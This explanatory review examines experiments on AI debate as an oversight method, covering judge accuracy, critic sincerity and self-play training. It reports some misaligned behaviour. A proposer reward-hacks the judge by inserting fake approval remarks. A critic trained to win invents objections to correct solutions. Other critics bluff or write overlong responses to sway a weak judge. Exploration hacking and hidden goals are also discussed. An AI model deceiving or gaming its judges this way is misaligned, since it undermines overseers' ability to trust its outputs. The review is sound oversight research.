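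A 14-point gain in macro-F1 can correspond to a smaller gain in ordinary accuracy. The judge's accuracy rose by 7.4 points for the larger Qwen pairing, from 80.5 to 87.9 per cent, and by about 11 points for the two logic pairings. Macro-F1 can also rise when a judge who is only guessing starts to reject more solutions, but guessing at the larger Qwen pairing's actual acceptance rates would have raised it by only about one point.

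### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the pairings where debate helped from those where it didn't. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.66 when it saw only the solution and 0.85 after it read the critic's opening. The critic's own decisions scored about 0.86. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pairing was less than one point better, so neither could help its judge much.

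In every pairing, including the two where debate made no difference, the debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage wasn't enough.

To test this condition more directly, the team kept the larger Qwen pairing's debates and changed only the judge and its prompt. They tried the original judge, Qwen3.5-35B, and one as large as the debaters, each with the original prompt and a simpler one. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

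| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

The debate scores barely changed, while the consultancy scores rose with a stronger judge or a simpler prompt, though the gain from the simpler prompt was not statistically significant. Debate therefore helped most when the judge was bad at evaluating the solution by itself.

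About half of the original 14-point gain depended on the prompt, so 7.3 points is the safer estimate. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. This sometimes led it to invent faults. In one debate, the judge said that a correct program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevented that. The gpt-oss judge, however, scored lower with a simpler prompt in every format, partly because it more often returned verdicts that the software couldn't read.

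The link between the critic's advantage and debate's gain is also partly arithmetic, because a judge that ends up about as accurate as the critic will have improved by about as much as it first trailed the critic. This doesn't explain why some judges catch up, which is the more interesting question.

### A judge who checks the objection

The other condition is that the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and note whether the judge had checked anything itself. The three judges that benefited from debate had done so in at least 78 per cent of their correct verdicts in every format, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but only 31 per cent after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67 to 53 per cent.

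No human checked these labels, and Claude Opus was also assessing a judge that was another version of itself. Still, the drop for gpt-oss is too large to dismiss easily, since a generally lenient reviewer would be lenient in both formats.

In a debate where the critic helped, the task was to build a tree of *n* connected points whose branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. When the judge saw only the solution, it reran the examples from the task and accepted the program. After the critic argued from the correct minimum, the judge worked through the problem again and tried *n* = 3 with a total of 3. The program failed to reject this input, even though the smallest total for three points is 5. But the critic had made a mistake in its opening, where it accepted *n* = 2 with a total of 2, although the minimum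 is 3.

The gpt-oss judge had an easier objection to check and still got it wrong. The proposer's program worked for every input except *n* = 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic pointed to this input but wrongly said the program would print 0. The judge wrongly claimed that the code had a special rule for *n* = 0 and accepted the solution with 99 per cent confidence. This verdict was wrong even though very confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable in the October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues.

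Critics also invented faults. On one puzzle, the critic worked out the correct answer, misread a 6 in the proposer's identical answer as a 7, and repeated the mistake after the proposer quoted the row back. Critics rejected a correct solution in at most 1.7 per cent of the logic debates but in 3 to 11 per cent of the code debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of how a program runs is easier to believe than a false rule for a puzzle, because the judge can check the rule against several worked examples.

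### One critique was enough

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. In the smaller Qwen pairing, adding those speeches changed 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections, but didn't improve macro-F1.

Dropping the later speeches cut the cost per problem by about half for the Opus pairing and almost two thirds for the larger Qwen pairing. A second consultant was not an effective substitute for the critic. On code, the second consultant made no significant difference with the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the smaller one.

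This is quite different from the original idea of debate, in which each reply can expose a flaw in the one before. These models weren't trained to debate, so they may not have been able to make good use of the extra rounds. But for checking a single answer with current models, asking a critic once seems more worthwhile than running a debate over several rounds.

### What the critic's choice adds

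Because the critic could agree, its decision was itself evidence of whether a solution was right. In the larger Qwen pairing, the odds that a solution was right were about 2.8:1 before the critic's decision. They rose to about 10:1 when the critic agreed, and when it disagreed, the odds were about 5.5:1 that the solution was wrong. A critic assigned to attack every solution would have disagreed every time, so only its arguments could have changed the odds from 2.8:1.

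Agreement mattered most in the Opus pairing. When the judge saw only the solutions, it rejected about a third of the correct ones, often on puzzles it couldn't solve itself. Adding the critic's opening raised the judge's acceptance of correct solutions by 33 percentage points and of wrong ones by 8.5 points. A critic that always had to object couldn't have confirmed that a solution was correct.

But if the critic's decision is so informative, the judge's role is less clear. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's accuracy was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have used the critic's decision alone with little loss of accuracy. This works only while the critic is honest, and the same objection applies to simply believing an expert. The judge's own checking is valuable mainly as protection against dishonest critics, and the May experiment had none.

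Judges can also accept a wrong solution when the critic honestly believes it is right. The critic agreed with 27 per cent of the wrong solutions in the larger Qwen pairing, 22 per cent in the Gemini pairing and 51 per cent in the Opus pairing. After debate, the judges accepted 33, 22 and 47 per cent respectively. Because these rates are so close, the judges probably accepted most of the wrong solutions that the critic had agreed with. On the logic puzzles, critics and judges who accepted a wrong solution had usually adopted the proposer's rule without testing it properly.

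### Why the two experiments disagree

The change in format explains only part of the difference. With two proposers, a debater can defend its own solution without examining the other one closely, whereas a critic's only job is to examine the proposer's solution. But at least three of debate's 11 losses in February used one proposer and a critic, a format much like the one that succeeded in May.

The choice of metric isn't the reason either, because ordinary accuracy also improved in the three successful pairings. The code problems are a more plausible reason. The May experiment replaced the faulty BigCodeBench tasks with competition problems that had more reliable tests, so a judge persuaded by a good explanation was less likely to be marked wrong.

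The judges probably mattered as well. Debate didn't help Qwen3-4B as a judge in either experiment, even though the debaters were much stronger in May. Small judges also have trouble when debaters are assigned sides, as Gemma-3-4B did in Carro and colleagues' October experiment. Letting debaters argue what they believe doesn't seem to make up for a judge that can't evaluate the arguments.

Five pairings are too few to settle which of these differences matters most. Debate helped both logic pairings but only one of the three code pairings, so the kind of task could be part of the reason. Each pairing met both of the team's conditions or neither, so we can't tell whether either condition would be enough alone. The two null results also don't rule out small gains of around 3 to 5 points.

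The conditions could also fit the results by luck. A measure that ranked five pairings at random would place the three successful ones highest one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues also considered two other measures, the judge's general ability and the debater's advantage at checking over solving. If all three measures were independent and irrelevant, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one fitted perfectly. Changing the judge while keeping the debates fixed gives stronger evidence for the critic's advantage, but the team reported this for only one pairing. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines where debate stops being useful for oversight.

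### The missing assigned critic

The February results show that debaters who defend their own solutions can still mislead a weak judge, and the May results show that a critic who is free to agree can help a capable judge. Neither experiment compared free debaters with assigned ones on the same problems, so an assigned critic might have done better or worse in either case.

An earlier project at New York University shows why the comparison is hard to make with code. As *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes, the team asked people with no programming experience which of two outputs a function would produce. Language models argued for the correct output half the time and the incorrect output the other half. After two pilots, the team dropped the design, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wouldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

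A critic makes the comparison easier because it only has to attack a solution, not defend a wrong one. Experimenters could give the same solutions to two copies of a model, let one decide whether to agree, and tell the other to argue that each solution is wrong. Telling only some judges whether the critic chose its side would then separate the value of the critic's choice from the quality of its objections. The assigned critic might find flaws that the free critic missed by agreeing too soon. But on correct programs it would have to invent flaws, and the gpt-oss and Qwen3-4B judges often didn't check such claims.

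## Debaters trained to win: what happens to sincerity

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' May experiment could agree with a solution they thought was right, and nobody trained them to do otherwise. But debate began as a training method, and training pushes a model towards whatever earns the most reward. Even if a debater is prompted to argue what it believes, whether it still does so after many rounds of training depends on what the judge rewards.

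### Practice in defending false answers

When an experimenter assigns the sides and trains a model to win, the model defends a wrong answer in about half of its debates. If it wins one of these, training reinforces whatever misled the judge, which gives the model practice at deception. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes a related danger outside debate, where optimising models to compete for customers, votes or attention can make them more successful but less likely to behave as their developers intended.

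The standard reply is that honesty should be the winning strategy in a zero-sum game because an opponent can expose lies. This assumes that debaters can choose their answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) points out that a debater with a free choice will, after enough training, defend whichever position is most likely to win. That position may not be the true one if, for example, the argument for the truth has more parts and is harder to defend. A debater assigned the false side can't switch to the true answer after losing, so it can only learn to defend the false one better.

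*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists further conditions. Training has to bring the debaters close to equilibrium, and a model could prevent this by never trying the strategies that training would reinforce (exploration hacking). The rules have to prevent obfuscated arguments, and the human judgments behind the reward have to be right often enough. Even if all this holds, the argument only limits how often the model makes mistakes, and the paper presents it as a research plan because nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on one such protocol and describe incentive misalignment, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

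### Self-play with assigned sides

Early attempts to train language models as debaters used assigned sides. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training a version of Claude 2 to argue for both answers to questions about the QuALITY stories. The training rewarded the argument that convinced the judge and penalised the other by the same amount. The model became more persuasive, but there was no strong sign that more skilful debaters made the judge more accurate.

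Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had more success with the same stories. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to convince a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. The training had three steps:

1. At each turn, the model writes two speeches for the same side.
2. The debate continues from each speech to the end. The speech's reward is the judge's average final confidence in that side.
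3. Training makes the model more likely to write the speech with the higher reward.

If the two speeches earn rewards r₁ and r₂, the model's target probability of preferring the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

For example, if one speech leaves the judge 60 per cent confident and the other 40 per cent, the model should learn to prefer the first about 80 per cent of the time.

Each round of training added 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions. Both speeches in a pair defended the same answer, which was wrong in half of the pairs. The model could therefore learn to argue better for either side, but not that the right side is the better one to choose. The NYU Alignment Research Group, where Arnesen and colleagues did this work, had asked in an earlier update whether a debate-trained model picks the right answer when it can choose its side, but this experiment didn't test that.

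Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points between the first and last versions of the debater. Training consultants had no such effect. The table gives the judge's accuracy averaged over all stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
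| Debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. Reading two opposing consultants, who never saw each other's speeches, was almost as useful as reading a debate, so the debaters' replies to each other can't have added much.

The debaters also didn't become obvious liars. By the end of training they quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which they hadn't used in training, judge the speeches. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51). Debate training seems to have taught skills that work on judges in general, while consultancy training seems to have taught some tricks specific to the original judge.

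This is mildly reassuring about training on assigned sides. But software verified the quotations, so quoting gave the debaters a way to both persuade and inform the judge. Where there is no evidence to verify, the same training might teach something worse.

### A proposer that picks its own answer

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published an experiment in which no one told the first debater what to defend. It studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model takes the place of the human raters. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. Each debate went as follows:

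1. Alice, the proposer, solves a competition-style mathematics problem and gives a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads her solution and responds.
3. The judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The judge never changes during training. It could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems on its own, slightly more than the debaters could at first, but they soon overtook it.

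For each problem, Alice writes several independent solutions, which may reach different answers, and training reinforces the ones the judge prefers. Training therefore also shapes which answer she chooses, unlike in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment.

The team compared debate with a single-player baseline, in which the judge rated Alice's solutions without a critic. It also trained a model on verified answers, to estimate the best result a perfect judge could produce.

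| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45 per cent

of the gap between the baseline and verified answers. This percentage is less certain than the 2-point gain itself, because the team trained only one model on verified answers. If that model's true peak were 75.85 per cent, the bottom of its estimated range, the same gain would be 66 per cent of the gap. The team also counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes its confidence in debate's advantage too high.

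More importantly, the baseline's accuracy fell after the peak as training continued, while debate's stayed level. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't know when to stop training.

### Why the judge stayed reliable

The baseline got worse because of reward hacking. Alice's reward kept rising, but she was earning it by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The team tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

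MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The four counts are the same as in macro-F1. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right. At first the judge accepts 63 of the right solutions and 9 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.61. Later she learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 right solutions and 24 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92 although she solves no more problems, and the judge's MCC falls to 0.29. These figures are invented, but the baseline followed this pattern.

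One of the baseline's problems concerned a boss who adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, in order, while a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. How many different orders are possible for the letters typed after lunch? Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 might or might not remain, with letter 9 always typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss might deliver it partway through the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the answer is

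Σ C(7, k) × (k + 2) = 704,

with k running from 0 to 7. Alice's solution included remarks in which Bob and the judge approved her logic, although there was no Bob in the baseline. The judge accepted her answer. By late in training, almost all of her solutions contained remarks of this kind.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives a general explanation. A judge without a reference answer rates how plausible a solution looks, and self-play finds the wrong solutions that look right.

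With Bob in the game, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice stopped showing the baseline's worst habits, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why debate had this effect. A likely reason is that Bob gets more reward whenever he exposes a weak solution, so a trick that fools an unaided judge may stop working once Bob learns to point it out. In one debate, the minimum value Alice claimed required three positive numbers to be the roots of a certain equation. Bob pointed out that the equation had only one real root at that value, and the judge ruled against her.

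Having the judge compare two solutions did not work as a substitute for a critic. When the team showed the judge two of Alice's solutions and asked for the better one, Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline.

The team also checked whether the players had stopped improving, by matching versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training. Bob seemed to level off about a quarter of the way through training and Alice at about 40 per cent. The team saw no sign of the cycling between honesty and dishonesty that Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018. These results are consistent with an equilibrium but don't prove one, because both players may have stopped finding better strategies.

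### The critic told to be honest

Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for Bob. They began the "Honest Broker" prompt by telling him that his "primary duty is to the truth". They told him to point out an error if it changed the answer and otherwise confirm that the solution was correct, and that misleading the judge would be a failure of his role. In the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, they told him to present the strongest possible evidence against Alice. If he couldn't find a mistake, he should direct the judge to the part of her solution that most needed checking, without suggesting that she was right.

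After training, Bob behaved the same way with either prompt. He attacked solutions whether they were right or wrong, sometimes by pointing out steps that Alice had skipped and sometimes by quibbling over the wording of the problem. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did.

The reward explains this. Suppose Alice's solution is correct. Bob earns 0 if he confirms it and all eight votes go to Alice, but 0.125 if he raises a doubtful objection and one vote changes. He still loses the debate, but training compares different critiques of the same solution, so it favours the objection. Kenton and colleagues observed that Bob's quibbles occasionally won him some of the votes but hardly ever a majority.

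When Alice is right, Bob earns less reward by honestly confirming her answer than by attacking it, unless the judge is so reliable that no attack would change a single vote, in which case the two can at best tie. When Alice is wrong, the reward favours honesty, because Bob earns more by explaining her mistake clearly. The prompt may affect how Bob behaves at the start, but the reward determines which behaviour remains after training.

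The evidence for the comparison is fairly thin. Only one of the four debate runs in the main results used a different prompt for Bob, and the team relied on a partly automated reading of the transcripts. But we would expect this result from the reward, which makes it easier to believe.

It's also hard to know how often Bob was arguing against his own belief. The team showed separately that the same kind of model can learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so he could probably have recognised many of the correct solutions he attacked. Some of his objections may still have reflected real doubts. Comparing each critique with his hidden reasoning, or with his answer when asked privately whether the solution was right, would help settle this.

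### Does a dishonest critic matter?

In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues for his client, guilty or not. Bob may lie, and the protocol would still be working as they intended, because they care only about Alice's answers. After training, developers would keep her first response and discard the rest of the debate. On this view, Bob's insincerity is an acceptable drawback of training Alice to be more accurate.

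There are two reasons to worry more about this. First, if Bob persuades the judge to reject a correct solution, Alice's reward falls even though she was right. Second, Alice and Bob are the same model. Developers can throw away Bob's speeches, but the model they deploy has spent about half of its training playing him. Kenton and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether debate training affects deception more generally, so there is no direct evidence that Bob's habits carry over to other tasks. Training two separate models would remove the second problem but double the memory needed for model weights.

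Alice is free to choose her answer, but Bob's reward effectively assigns him the case against it, so the original objection to assigned sides still applies in part.

### Paying the critic for the truth

The obvious remedy is to reward Bob for helping the judge reach the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with Alice's model fixed and an answer key available. In one version, Bob earned a reward for judging each solution correctly himself, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, he earned a reward for convincing the judge of the truth, so confirming a correct solution could bring as much reward as exposing a wrong one, but he improved only slowly.

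The difference suggests that the main difficulty was persuading the judge. Its votes may have been too noisy for Bob to learn from, or its initial judgment may have been too hard to change. A false objection to a correct solution only has to create doubt, whereas a critic arguing for the truth may have to overcome a mistake the judge has already made.

Even a faster version of this training would have limited use, because developers must already know which solutions are right, and they can then train Alice on verified answers instead. A critic trained this way on mathematics might remain honest on questions without an answer key, but the experiment didn't test that.

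The team also tried allowing draws, which might give an honest critic a way to stop arguing, and using a critic that wasn't trained alongside Alice. In preliminary runs, neither change did better than the single-player baseline.

### Proposers told to answer wrongly

Rewards can also override a dishonest instruction. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give a wrong answer and hide a subtle mistake in her reasoning. At first she obeyed, though her solution sometimes included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Over time she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. Her peak accuracy was close to what she reached with the normal prompt.

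Alice learned to disregard the prompt in the single-player baseline as well as in debate, so Bob can't be the only reason. Correct solutions convinced the judge more often than deliberately wrong ones. In the baseline with a weaker judge, Alice learned to disregard the prompt during about the first fifth of training, then mostly learned to exploit the judge.

When the team told Bob to mislead the weaker judge, training didn't stop him from inventing errors, and the judge kept accepting them. Nothing in Bob's reward favoured honest criticism. Alice's reward did favour correct answers, and her accuracy still rose about as much as when Bob had his normal prompt, although the judge's verdicts were worse.

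Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt is a mild form of misalignment. A model that had learned to pursue a hidden goal might give correct answers during training and still keep the goal. It might also avoid trying the honest strategies that training would reinforce. This is called exploration hacking, and the safety case sketch has to rule it out.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob also learned to influence the judge in ways that had little to do with mathematics. In preliminary runs without a length limit, his responses grew much longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it. But a short limit may also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

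The problem was worse when the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it voted. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and Alice more accurate, though she too became more aggressive in her replies. With the normal judge, the extra reply made no difference.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, using a Qwen model on an easier set of mathematics problems. They limited how much the model could reason because it could already solve most of the problems. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

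Easier problems give a critic less reason to be honest. If 75 per cent of Alice's solutions are right, a critic that exposes every mistake and confirms everything else gets an average reward of at most 0.25. If 95 per cent are right, it gets at most 0.05, and it can get more only by persuading the judge to reject correct solutions. The incentive to be honest also weakens as training improves the proposer, because an honest critic can get less reward and a dishonest one has more to gain. A developer may therefore have to keep supplying harder problems.

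### Whether the critic needs training at all

If training makes critics dishonest, a developer could train only the proposer. Gould and colleagues, at the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested something close to this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), imitating training by selecting among many samples. For each of 28 problems in code, formal proofs and grid puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored each pair of solution and critique.

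A best-of-n proposer draws n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If there are N solutions ranked from worst to best, it chooses the one in position i with probability

(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2 per cent chance of being selected when n is 1 and about an 18 per cent chance when n is 10. The same method in reverse selects the most damaging critiques. The team could therefore increase the pressure on each player separately, which is difficult in real training.

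Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest made the proposer less accurate on the code problems. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques had almost no further effect on any of the three kinds of problem. A reply from the proposer raised accuracy on code and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) likewise found no net gain from using competition between models as a training reward.

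If these results carry over to real training, developers could get most of debate's benefit from a critic that nobody has rewarded for misleading the judge. But the results conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which using a fixed critic was no better than using none.

Best-of-n selection and training may apply different kinds of pressure. Best-of-n selection treats each problem separately, so it can't reuse a trick found on one problem to win on others. Training can reuse such tricks, and Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince the judge generalised to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws. A fixed critic would be part of the source of reward, so Alice could learn to write wrong solutions that the critic fails to challenge. Gould and colleagues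 also caution that their problems may have been too easy, or their selection too weak, to reveal the benefits of a stronger critic.

### When a sincere role lasts

Alice has a reason to give correct answers as long as they earn more votes than wrong ones. When she trained without a critic, she found more and more problems on which a wrong answer could earn just as many votes. Debate slowed this, at least in mathematics, where Bob can often point to a step that the judge can check. On questions of value or taste there may be no such step, and a persuasive wrong answer may earn as many votes as a good one.

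Bob's position is different because a reward of 1 − r gives him no incentive to confirm a correct solution, however good the judge is. A critic can stay sincere if developers leave it untrained, but it may then fall behind the proposer. If they train it, they need a reward that scores an honest confirmation at least as highly as a misleading attack. The only such reward Kenton and colleagues have tested so far requires knowing the answers in advance.
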